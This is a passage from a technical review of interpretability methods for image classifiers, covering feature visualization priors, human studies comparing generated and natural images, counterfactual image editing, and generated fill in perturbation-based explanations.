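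The penalty strengths have to span a useful range. *Feature Accentuation* tested many values of the strength, λ, on 50 photographs with two classifiers. Below a certain range, the images were the same as with no penalty, and above it they were indistinguishable from the original photographs. The range differed between the classifiers but hardly varied between photographs, so researchers need to find it only once for each model layer.

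### Editing the picture

The most direct control is to remove a suspect feature from the picture and measure the activation again. The new measurement involves neither the generator nor the search. The table shows this test for the two-feature example, with the original correlation of 0.8 and β = 2.

| Unit's weights for A and B | Generated picture | Activation | Activation without B |
|---|---|---|---|
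| (1, 0) | (2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (3.6, 3.6) | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| (1, −0.5) | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| (1, −0.8) | (0.72, 0) | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Removing B leaves the activation of the unit that ignores B at 2, so B is an artifact for that unit. It halves the activation of the unit with weights (1, 1) and raises that of the unit with weights (1, −0.5). The last unit's picture contains no B to remove, but adding B would lower the activation, so additions are worth testing as well as removals.

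Real units are not linear, so removing a feature may not change a unit's activation even when the unit responds to that feature. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of A and B. For a picture with A = 2 and B = 1.6, removing B leaves the activation at 2, although B alone would give 1.6. Testing each feature by itself would reveal the response to B.

Removing something from an image requires putting something else in its place. A grey patch over the grass introduces new edges and colours, which may themselves lower the activation. Binder and colleagues note that such tests produce increasingly unnatural images, and they replaced regions with a blurred copy to reduce the problem. A researcher can also make a similar edit somewhere unimportant, or replace the grass with several other surfaces, such as sand and concrete. A fall only when the grass disappears is much better evidence than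 a fall after one edit. Filling the gap with a generative model makes the result look more natural but introduces another prior.

Edits to real inputs can also test a generated explanation. Nguyen and colleagues used their generator to make videos for a network that recognizes human activities, and the frames did not follow smoothly from one another. The generator could have been at fault, because it draws each frame as a separate image. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classification hardly changed. The network made little use of frame order, so the search did not favor smooth sequences.

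Editing a generated picture shows only how the unit responds to that picture. The result may not hold for photographs, since *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that a network processes generated pictures and photographs differently.

### A short protocol

The controls catch different errors, and the cheaper ones can come first:

1. **Fix the settings before looking at the results.** Make pictures from several random starts and list the features that the conclusion depends on. This guards against choosing settings or pictures because they look convincing.
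2. **Edit the picture.** Remove each listed feature, test it alone, and add it to pictures that lack it. If none of this affects the activation, the feature is probably an artifact. If removing an ugly texture lowers the activation and comparable edits elsewhere don't, it would be a mistake to dismiss the texture as noise.
3. **Change the prior.** Vary its strength to find default content, then use a generator trained on different data, or no generator. This catches biases that appear in every run with the original generator.
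4. **Randomize all the target model's weights.** Run the same search again and look for content that survives. This catches effects of the architecture or the prior that a reader might mistake for learning.
5. **Train a network for which the right picture is known.** This takes the most work, but it can show whether the generator is able to draw a feature at all. It catches the error of blaming the generator for an odd picture that reflects what the unit learned, and the error of concluding that a unit ignores something the generator can't draw.

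## Comparing generated images with natural images

A preferred image is meant to help people understand how a network responds to photographs, so photographs are an obvious standard for judging it. Researchers have measured how similarly a network processes the two kinds of image. They have also asked people to predict how a unit will respond to a photograph, giving some people generated images as a guide and others photographs that excite the unit.

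### Does the network process them alike?

*Don't trust your eyes*, by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, compares generated images with photographs one layer at a time. If a generated picture of a cat shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate mostly the same units as photographs of cats do, in earlier layers as well as the last.

The researchers tested Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. They made pictures for units in its last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so they knew which photographs to compare them with. The test went as follows:

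1. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and generated ten pictures for each, using the Fourier search of Olah and colleagues.
2. They ran the pictures through the network along with ImageNet validation photographs, leaving out photographs that the network misclassified.
3. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by two images using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both lists of activations have the same order from lowest to highest, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
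4. They averaged the correlations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (*s*_same), two photographs of different classes (*s*_diff), and a photograph and a generated picture of the same class (*s*_gen).

Comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample. They then put the result for each layer on a common scale:

score = (*s*_gen − *s*_diff) / (*s*_same − *s*_diff)

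A score of 1 means that the generated picture resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the correlation in some layer is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.21 between generated pictures and photographs of their class, the score is 0.1.

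The score stayed around 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a generated image of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave much the same result.

Some of this is harmless, because early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and a good drawing of a cat would differ from a photograph in these too. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences, but they expect a good visualization to match photographs in the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects and other complex features. They conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs, because the low scores continue into the middle layers. The higher scores in the layers near the end are only modest evidence in the images' favour,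 since the search directly raises the activation of a unit in the last layer.

Their conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The correlation treats the same channel at different positions as separate values, so a picture with the right parts in unusual places would get a low score. Averaging each channel over all positions first would show how much of the gap comes from the layout. A low score is also weak evidence about any single feature. An ear in a generated picture might activate the "cat" unit just as ears in photographs do, even if the texture around it appears in no photograph.

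A reviewer asked whether the generated pictures failed simply because they were unlike the training data, so the researchers repeated the analysis with two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains only things outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than the generated pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Moderate unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result. But the researchers acknowledge that the generated pictures may be much further from the training data than NINCO is.

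The test covered one network, ten classes, output units only and a single visualization method. Hidden units are harder to test because nobody knows in advance which photographs their pictures should resemble. Newer methods may do better. VITAL should score higher, at least if the measure ignores position, because it matches the activations of reference photographs in several layers. Görgün and colleagues did not run this test, but they mapped the activations in the last hidden layer for five breeds of dog. VITAL's images fell among photographs of the right breed, while images from the Fourier search clustered in one spot far from any photograph. This map covers only one late layer and, like FID, favours a method that matches activations.

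Even a perfect score would not rule out artifacts. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass and its generated picture shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture passes even though the cow is an artifact. Methods with a strong natural-image prior are probably the most likely to pass, but they are also the most likely to add things that usually appear with an object, such as grass under a lawn mower, whether or not the unit responds to them.

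### What the extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also modified networks so that their visualizations show arbitrary pictures, such as the *Mona Lisa*, while the networks still classify photographs almost exactly as before. They then asked what one can conclude with certainty from a visualization of a network that nobody has tampered with.

Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's activation for an image *x* whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Activation maximization looks for the image *x*_max with the highest activation, *f*_max, and minimization looks for the image *x*_min with the lowest, *f*_min. Suppose both searches succeed. How well can someone who knows these two images and their activations predict *f*(*x*) for a new image?

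One safe method is to predict the midpoint, (*f*_min + *f*_max)/2, for every image. All activations lie between the two extremes, so the error is never more than half the range:

|*f*(*x*) − (*f*_min + *f*_max)/2| ≤ (*f*_max − *f*_min)/2

This prediction does not use the two images. According to the theorem, using them does not guarantee a better prediction. For any prediction rule and any unit, there is a unit with the same extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

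Two functions of a single number show why:

*f*₁(*x*) = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*f*₂(*x*) = min(1, 2*x*)

| *x* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁(*x*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *f*₂(*x*) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here *x* could describe a blend from a unit's least preferred image, at 0, to its most preferred image, at 1. Both functions have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so they can have identical visualizations. At *x* = 0.5, *f*₁ is 0 and *f*₂ is 1. If someone predicts *p*, the error is *p* for *f*₁ and 1 − *p* for *f*₂, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. Each function also reaches one of its extremes at other points, but tilting the flat stretches slightly would make the extremes unique and barely change the result.

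A very small neural network can compute either function, so the theorem also holds if the predictor knows that *f* is a neural network. It even holds for functions that only rise or only fall. A second theorem shows that the predictor can't reliably tell from the two extremes even whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Reliable prediction requires much stronger assumptions. If *f* is a straight line in one variable, for instance, the two extremes determine it.

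Even a linear function of two variables can be ambiguous. Let A be the amount of lawn mower in an image and B the amount of grass, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes A, so it detects mowers. Another computes 1 − B, so it detects the absence of grass. Both reach their maximum for a mower without grass, (1, 0), and their minimum for grass without a mower, (0, 1). For a mower on grass, (1, 1), the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

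A prior on the image can add artifacts, but in such cases it can also make the image more informative. In the earlier two-feature example with an uncorrelated prior, the generated image was the unit's weights multiplied by β, so it showed how much each feature mattered to the unit.

### How much a worst case matters

The theorem shows that misleading pairs of units exist, but it doesn't show that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their examples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They leave open how often ordinary training leads to such functions, because answering that would require solving some very large problems in learning theory.

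The theorem's argument also applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, because two simple functions can agree on their top ten photographs and still differ greatly on nearby images. More generally, a few images can't determine how a unit responds to all others unless one assumes something about the unit. People routinely make such assumptions, for example that an image halfway to the preferred one will produce a moderate response. Only experiments can show whether these assumptions hold for trained networks.

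To look for evidence of this, the researchers started searches from photographs for 84 units of Inception-V1 and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction over the first steps. For a linear unit, it wouldn't change at all. People had been better at predicting the responses of units whose gradient turned less, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But a second measure, the distance between the whole search path and a straight line, showed no relation to people's accuracy (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

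### Can people predict a unit's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much generated images help people predict the responses of hidden units. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs and had to pick the one with a very high activation for some channel of Inception-V1. The other had a very low activation. As a guide, the participant usually saw nine other images with high activations and nine with low ones. These were either all photographs or all generated with the method of Olah and colleagues.

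In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. Without any guide, their accuracy was close to chance (50%). Photographs also made them more confident and, when they were right, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 72% of the time with generated images and 91% with photographs. When the guide was a single image with a high activation, they chose correctly 64% and 73% of the time, respectively.

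Participants familiar with such networks performed about as well as those who weren't, and channels hand-picked for their interpretable pictures gave only slightly better results than random ones. Neither difference was significant, so a lack of expertise or an unlucky choice of channels probably doesn't explain why generated images performed worse.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the images participants judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues respond that explanations are mainly supposed to help people understand how units behave on natural inputs. This is reasonable if the goal is prediction. But the task doesn't show why a participant chose correctly. If all nine photographs show a bird on a branch, a participant can choose another bird on a branch and be right without knowing whether the bird or the branch excites the channel.

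Generated images are supposed to show this distinction better. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim with a different task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

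Five groups of 50 people were recruited online. One group had no guide, and the other four each had a different one: generated images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The group with generated images was right 67% of the time, and the group with no guide was right 60% of the time. The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants.

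| Experiment | Participants | Generated images (%) | Photographs (%) | No guide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 82 | 92 | near 50 |
| Same study, second experiment, nine high and nine low images | 23 | 72 | 91 | – |
| Same study, second experiment, one high image | 23 | 64 | 73 | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 50 per group | 67 | 66–67 | 60 |

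In the covering task, generated images no longer helped less than natural images, but they did not help more either, even though they supposedly isolate causes. None of the guides helped much. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored about 63% by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible. Participants' choices agreed most closely with a rule that kept the most eye-catching part of the photograph uncovered, so people may have relied partly on what stood out to them.

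The results don't prove that generated images are useless for finding causes. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. The square was also crude and could easily cover both a bird and the branch beneath it. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation, which suggests that some trials were hard because the intervention had little effect.

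### Larger experiments and harder photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the earlier task of choosing between two different photographs. They recruited more than 1,900 people online and studied nine networks, most of them larger or newer than Inception-V1. About 30 people judged each of 84 randomly chosen units per network. They made no generated images for vision transformers because they thought no existing method was well enough justified.

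With photographs as a guide, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks. Generated images were less helpful for every network on which Zimmermann and colleagues tested them. The gap found in 2020 was therefore not limited to Inception-V1, although the visualization method was essentially the same as before. Olah and colleagues had tuned that method for Inception-V1, so Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each network. They chose the number of steps based on the activation the image had reached, not by how it looked.

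One network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its generated images helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though still less than photographs did. Such training should leave fewer invisible patterns that the search can introduce into the images. The improvement suggests that these patterns, which may be real features or blind spots of the network, are part of why generated images are hard for people to interpret.

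In all the experiments described so far, the photographs to be judged came from the extremes of a unit's range. The 2023 study also tested two of its networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, while keeping the guide images the same. Accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing when the guides were generated images. It also fell sharply when the guides were photographs, and fell further when the photographs to be judged came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

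The theorem allows for this kind of failure, and here it occurs in ordinary trained networks. Images from the top of a unit's activation range helped people recognize other images from the top, but didn't help them rank photographs that activated the unit only slightly less. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder task was still fair, because the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme values. However, a smooth distribution doesn't show that the same feature produces both high and moderate activations. For instance, the pictures for Zhou and colleagues' tennis-ball feature changed at lower activations.

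*Don't trust your eyes* suggests that photographs may help people more because the network processes generated images differently. This explanation fits the experiments with two separate photographs, but it doesn't explain why the advantage disappeared in the covering task. The processing test also used output units, while the experiments on people used mostly hidden units.

The question is still open for newer methods. Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with MACO on the covering task, but no group had photographs as a guide, so the result doesn't show whether VITAL would help people more than looking at the photographs it uses as references.

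### The limits of photographs

Photographs chosen because they strongly activate a unit can mislead people about what the unit detects, even though all their details come from real scenes rather than a generator.

A search can only find photographs that are in the collection, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the best of these may excite a feature only weakly. Researchers also often search only part of a collection to save computing time, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in 2021 when they used about half of the ImageNet training set. If a unit responds to a combination that rarely occurs, its top photographs may show only parts of that combination. A generated image can show the whole combination, at least if the generator can draw it.

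Some features also occur together in photographs. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so it's hard to tell from dog photographs which of the two a unit detects.

In the earlier two-feature example, features A and B have a correlation of 0.8 across photographs, and a unit responds only to A. Photographs with A = 2 have an average B of 1.6, and the generated picture for this unit was also (2, 1.6). Here, replacing the generated picture with a typical top photograph would leave the reader with the same wrong idea about B.

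But individual photographs vary around that average. Among those with A = 2, B has a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

About 4 in 1,000 of these photographs have a B of zero or less. A display of the top nine would probably include none of them, but a large collection might include several. These exceptions may be the most useful photographs, because if a mower on concrete excites the unit as much as a mower on grass does, the unit doesn't need the grass.

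The photographs that activate a network most strongly can also be deliberately made misleading. Geirhos and colleagues cite research in which others altered a network so that these photographs changed while its generated images stayed the same. Photographs automatically pass the processing test that Geirhos and colleagues use, because it checks whether the network processes an image as it would a photograph. Passing therefore doesn't show that a reader will draw the right conclusion from the image.

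### Forming a hypothesis and confirming it

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. The experiments on people support the exploratory use. In the 2020 study, generated images raised accuracy from near 50% to 82%, so they clearly carried information about the units. They can also exaggerate a feature that is faint in photographs, or combine features that never appear together in the collection. During exploration, an artifact usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary check.

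Confirmation requires evidence that could show the hypothesis to be wrong. If a generated picture suggests that a unit responds to grass, another picture from the same generator won't settle the matter, but photographs can help if researchers choose them for what they show rather than for how strongly they excite the unit:

1. Write down the hypothesis, including what would count against it.
2. Collect photographs of mowers on grass, mowers on other surfaces and grass without mowers. None of them should have played a part in forming the hypothesis.
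3. Measure the unit's activation for every photograph, including those with moderate and low activations.
4. Estimate the effect of each feature while holding the other constant.

For a linear unit, the last step can be an ordinary regression:

activation = *w*_A · A + *w*_B · B

In the two-feature example, this recovers the weights (1, 0) despite the correlation of 0.8, because A and B still vary separately to some extent. Real units aren't linear, and people may disagree about how much grass an image contains, but the comparison still addresses the right question. Including moderate activations also guards against the problem found in the 2023 study, where an explanation works only for the most extreme photographs.

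Geirhos and colleagues also advise researchers always to combine visualizations with other methods, including photographs from the dataset. Showing both kinds of image side by side may not help much. In the covering task, the group that saw five photographs and four generated images did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. A photograph is more useful when it tests a specific idea suggested by the generated image, such as a photograph of the mower without the grass.

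Sometimes the photographs don't allow such a test. If every mower in the collection appears with grass in the same proportion, A and B always rise and fall together, and any pair of weights with the same combined effect fits the data equally well. A larger sample of similar photographs would not help, so the researcher has to take new photographs or alter existing ones so that A and B vary separately.

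## Edited images: counterfactuals and filled-in regions

Researchers often use a generator to edit images, because changing only one thing in each of thousands of photographs by hand is rarely practical. The generator may edit a photograph into a counterfactual image, or fill in a region that the researcher has removed. In both cases, it can change more than the researcher intended.

### Making a counterfactual image

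Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, describe the usual procedure. An encoder turns the photograph *x* into a code *z*, from which a generator *g* can draw a picture much like the original. A search then looks for a new code *z*′ that minimizes

*L*_class(*f*(*g*(*z*′)), target) + λ · *L*_dist(*g*(*z*), *g*(*z*′))

Here *f* is the classifier, and the first term is small when *f* gives the target answer. The second term grows as the edited image differs more from the unedited reconstruction, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The generator then decodes *z*′ into the counterfactual image. A second family of methods trains the generator with the classifier's answer as an extra input, so changing that input changes the image without a search.

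The generator helps avoid adversarial examples, which a search over pixels tends to produce, especially if the search puts too much weight on staying close to the original. With a generator, the change is usually visible, so the reader compares the two pictures and concludes that the classifier's answer depends on what differs. That conclusion can be wrong for several reasons.

### Attributes that change together

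The associations that can put grass under a lawn mower also affect edited photographs. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a classifier that tells young faces from old ones. A generator set only to make a face older may also turn the hair grey, and the reader then can't tell which change the classifier responded to.

They address this by specifying both age and grey hair when they edit faces from CelebA with StarGAN, a generator that redraws a photograph to match a list of attributes. During StarGAN's training, classifiers check the pictures for every attribute on the list, which pushes StarGAN to keep age and grey hair separate. A causal model, which describes how the attributes influence one another, then determines how likely an older version of the person is to have grey hair or glasses. The method averages the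 outputs of the classifier being explained over these versions.

For one woman, the classifier still labelled the older version young when it had neither grey hair nor glasses, but labelled it old when it had either or both. The method estimated a 0.121 probability that ageing her would change the label, compared with zero when the attributes were treated as independent.

Bjøru and colleagues also looked at all the test faces that the classifier had classified as young. Adding grey hair to those without it changed the classification to "old" with a probability of 0.318 (0.580 for men and 0.181 for women). They acknowledge that the grey-haired pictures were comparatively poor, presumably because the training data contained few examples, and that this may have contributed to the effect. StarGAN also generated the pictures with added glasses, but adding glasses changed the classification with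 a probability of only 0.002, so passing a face through StarGAN can't by itself explain the effect of grey hair, although a fault specific to the grey-haired pictures still could.

Naming attributes separates only the ones named, so wrinkles and bags under the eyes still change when age does. Bjøru and colleagues also checked the separation only by looking at the pictures.

### The round trip

Encoding a photograph and decoding it again loses some detail, and the generator replaces this with detail of its own. The classifier's score may therefore change before any edit. The numbers in this example are invented:

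| Picture | Score for "diseased" |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.20 |
| Encoded and decoded, no edit | 0.45 |
| Encoded, edited and decoded | 0.80 |

Of the total change of 0.60, 0.25 came from the round trip and 0.35 from the edit. Someone who sees only the first and last scores would attribute all of it to the edit. If the round trip had raised the score to 0.55, the classifier's answer would have changed without any edit.

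The control is to measure the middle score, which takes one extra pass through the generator and the classifier. LeapFactual, the method of Cao and colleagues, includes part of this control because it takes the starting label from the reconstruction, so a label that the round trip has already changed doesn't count as a success. In their tests on handwritten digits, they also measured similarity against the reconstruction, so those figures exclude changes made by the round trip. A reader who sees the counterfactual next to the original photograph sees the changes from the round trip and the edit together.

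Reconstruction can lose considerable detail. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) reports reconstructions of healthy brain scans with a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 decibels, or a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range. A refined version reached 38 decibels, or about 1.2%. That error is still about 3 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and Mouton and colleagues trained classifiers on patterns of no more than 4 steps. Reconstruction errors may hardly affect the score because, unlike those patterns, they are not deliberately constructed, but even a reconstruction that looks perfect needs checking.

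The refinement works out how the edit changes the generator's internal features, then applies that change to a more detailed encoding of the original. A cruder version would work with any generator. It adds the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the photograph itself:

*x* + *g*(*z*′) − *g*(*z*)

If the score changes as much as it did between the two reconstructions, the edit is probably responsible.

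### Changes too small to see

A generator makes adversarial changes less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the search still follows the classifier's score. An edited face might have a slightly wider smile and also a faint pattern across the skin. If the pattern is what changes the classifier's output, the smile is incidental, even though it is the only change the reader notices.

One way to check whether the visible edit changed the network's answer is to split the difference between the two pictures into a visible part, *v*, and a faint remainder, *h*, and measure *f*(*x* + *v*) and *f*(*x* + *h*) separately. If *h* alone changes the answer and *v* alone doesn't, the visible edit doesn't explain the change. The split needs care because a sharp cut-off between the two parts can introduce new edges.

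He and Gori's comparison of methods on brain scans shows why this is worth checking. ACE, which uses a diffusion model to turn adversarial noise into natural-looking changes, made the classifier detect a tumour in 97.7% of healthy scans. DiME, another diffusion method, did so in 94.7%, but its average change per pixel was almost nine times as large. A small tumour would also keep the average low, so ACE's low average doesn't prove that its edits were adversarial. However, He and Gori observe that the tumours added by diffusion methods were often small or in the wrong place.

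Kelly and colleagues argue that if a faint change that doesn't resemble disease makes a model answer "diseased", an audit should expose it. It is a mistake to attribute that answer to the visible change instead.

### Limiting the generator's part

LeapFactual is designed to change only what relates to the class. An additional network learns to move codes in two directions, one that removes information about the current class and one that adds information about the target class. The method moves the codes in small steps and checks the classifier's output after each. On handwritten digits, 98.7% of its edits reached the target label, compared with 82.8% for the usual search and 94.2% for a generator that takes the label as an input. It also changed the area of the digits less than either alternative.

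But the additional network learns about the classifier only from its labels. It learns what pictures with each label typically look like, so it may add features that usually accompany a label even if the classifier doesn't use them.

A variant of LeapFactual keeps editing an image after the classifier's answer has changed, adding more features of the target class. It is meant for cases where the classifier's boundary between two classes differs from the true one. Cao and colleagues tested it on a galaxy classifier that was trained on only a fifth of the available images and was 81.1% accurate. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to the training images lowered the accuracy to 79.7%, while adding the variant's counterfactuals raised it to 82.4%. The variant's images therefore seem to show more of what distinguishes the galaxies. The extra changes can help improve a classifier, but they can't explain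 why its answer changed, because they were made afterward.

Kelly and colleagues use no generator. To turn a scan that the classifier calls healthy into one it calls diseased, their method works as follows:

1. It finds the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased.
2. It takes the brightness values from the smallest region of that scan that is enough to produce the answer "diseased".
3. It marks a small rectangle in the healthy scan and moves the pixels inside it towards those values, one step at a time.
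4. If the answer doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.
5. When the answer changes, it smooths the outline of the rectangle.

The version that worked best takes its values from a region that is both sufficient and necessary for the answer. It succeeded on 85% of 560 brain scans within set limits on how much the image could change, and on 67% of 277 skin images within different limits. When larger changes were allowed, the generative methods did better on the skin images, but they often altered most of the image. One of them, a generative adversarial network, turned different scans into nearly identical ones, so its output depended little on the patient.

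The method uses no generator, so the edited scan can't reflect what a generator has learned about plausible scans. The result still depends on the choice of reference scan and on the rectangle's position and shape. The method also copies brightness values rather than shapes, so the classifier might be responding to the edge of the patch. Filling the same rectangle with values from healthy tissue would test this.

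Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, do not generate an image, partly because generators introduce visual artifacts, leave out objects and inherit biases. Their classifier predicts whether a photograph is private from its embedding, a vector in a space shared by images and text. To test whether "baby" matters, they subtract a vector for that word from the embedding and run the classifier again. This avoids having to generate an edited image and encode it, but attributes can still change together. Subtracting "baby" also reduced the similarity to "one year old", and the new vector may not correspond to any possible photograph.

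### Edits that don't involve the classifier

He and Gori go further by leaving the classifier out of the editing. Their method learns from two sets of images, such as healthy brains and brains with tumours. It splits the code of each image into a part common to both sets and a part specific to one, then swaps the specific parts. They present this as a counterfactual explanation that is less sensitive to the classifier's biases, such as its reliance on shortcuts.

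An explanation of a classifier should reveal its biases, among other things. The edited scans would be the same for any classifier, even one with random weights, so they explain only how the two sets of images differ. If the scans with tumours had come from a different scanner, the method would probably treat that scanner's traces as specific to the set and add them along with the tumour.

The edits can still serve as test images. When He and Gori ran a classifier on them, its prediction changed for 95.3% of the scans with an added tumour and 91.4% of those with a tumour removed, which is about as often as with the best classifier-guided methods. Since the editing never used the classifier's gradient, it can't have produced an adversarial change aimed at that classifier. This is good evidence that the classifier responds to something that differs between the two sets, but it doesn't identify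 what that is.

### Removing part of an image

Perturbation-based methods hide a region to find out whether the classifier uses it. If *m* is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the altered picture is

*x̄* = *x* · (1 − *m*) + fill · *m*

and the importance of the region is the fall in the score, *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x̄*). An ordinary convolutional network can't process an image with a hole in it, so the result always depends partly on the fill.

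Plain patches are the simplest way to fill in a region. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs. As they covered more of the image, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original content. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first.

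This makes explanations based on such patches unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different patch colours, and the regions it picked out for different colours agreed only slightly more than random ones would. When they then removed the regions LIME had ranked highest, the classifier's answers changed about as often as when they removed regions chosen at random.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example with a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey patch reduced the score for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out background areas reduced it to 0.003, although the car was still there. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the background matters far more than the car.

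Blur has the opposite weakness, because it can leave the evidence in place. Agarwal and Nguyen hid the bird in 1,000 photographs in four ways. The classifier recognized 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after grey fill, 8.9% after generated fill and 4.4% after random noise. The outline of the bird remained visible after every treatment except generated fill. Noise gave the lowest figure, but it may have confused the classifier as well as hidden the bird.

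Some remedies keep the plain patch. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, a 2021 paper, adjusts the result according to how familiar each altered image looks. Jain and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the ResNet on images with half the squares missing, but retraining changes the weights, so the explanation then applies to a different network. They preferred to use vision transformers, which divide an image into pieces called tokens and can process any subset of them. The hidden tokens can then be dropped instead of filled in. The transformer usually kept its original answer, or gave a related one, even with large parts of the image missing. This solution doesn't help with convolutional networks.

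### Generated fill

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, fill the gap with a generator that looks at the rest of the picture. They want the average score over everything that could plausibly have been there:

*p*(class | rest) = average over fills of *p*(class | fill, rest)

In one test, researchers removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, which should leave most of the evidence intact. Filling the gaps with generated content restored more of the classifier's score for the correct class than filling them with grey, blur or noise. Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar advantage when they slid a patch over areas outside the object. The score changed by 0.09 on average with a grey patch and by 0.04 with generated fill.

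A generator's ability to restore missing content is a problem when that content is the evidence being tested. If a researcher hides the grass around a lawn mower, the generator may paint the grass back because the mower is still visible. In the earlier two-feature example, a unit with weights (1, 1) has an activation of 3.6 on a photograph with A = 2 and B = 1.6. If B is hidden, a perfect generator fills it with 1.6 on average, because that is what usually accompanies A = 2. The average activation stays at 3.6, and B appears not to matter. If the original photograph had no B, the fill would raise the average activation from 2 to 3.6. Generated fill therefore measures the difference in effect between a region's actual content and the content the generator predicts, so a region with typical content will look unimportant even if the unit depends on it.

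The way a method searches for important regions affects this. Chang and colleagues look for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the generator fills in everything else. With their strongest generator, the marked regions were compact, and the classifier recognized them well when cropped and enlarged. But when Agarwal and Nguyen gave the same generator only a bird and asked it for the background, it pasted feathers and beaks there. A small piece of the bird may therefore keep the score high because the generator adds more bird parts, and the map would then leave out parts that the classifier needs.

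Agarwal and Nguyen look instead for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the class score. In their tests, boxes drawn from these maps missed the object in 24.0% of images, versus 27.9% for Chang and colleagues' method. Chang and colleagues had also tried this kind of search and found that it produced more artifacts. They suspect that one class's score is too easy to lower, because raising any of the other 999 is enough, as in an adversarial example. The box comparison also assumes that the classifier uses the object, and a map that marks only the object is wrong if the classifier relies on the background.

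Generators have since become part of the benchmarks for these maps. *IBO* (2024) proposes generated fill for evaluating explanations of tissue images, where black patches can produce samples unlike any real tissue. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deliberately add new evidence, using Stable Diffusion to paint the classifier's second choice into the patches that a map marks as most important. A map gets credit only if the classifier switches to that class. This excludes the irrelevant answers that plain patches produce, and it separates real maps from random ones more clearly than deleting, blurring or averaging pixels does.

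The choice of fill changed which explanation method ranked highest. For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked highest on the older tests, while GradCAM or FullGrad did on the new one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad had benefited from its scattered maps, because covering scattered pixels produces especially unfamiliar images. But they also acknowledge that Stable Diffusion has trouble filling isolated pixels, which is why they work with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A correct but scattered map could therefore score badly because Stable Diffusion can't generate a recognizable object in the gaps.

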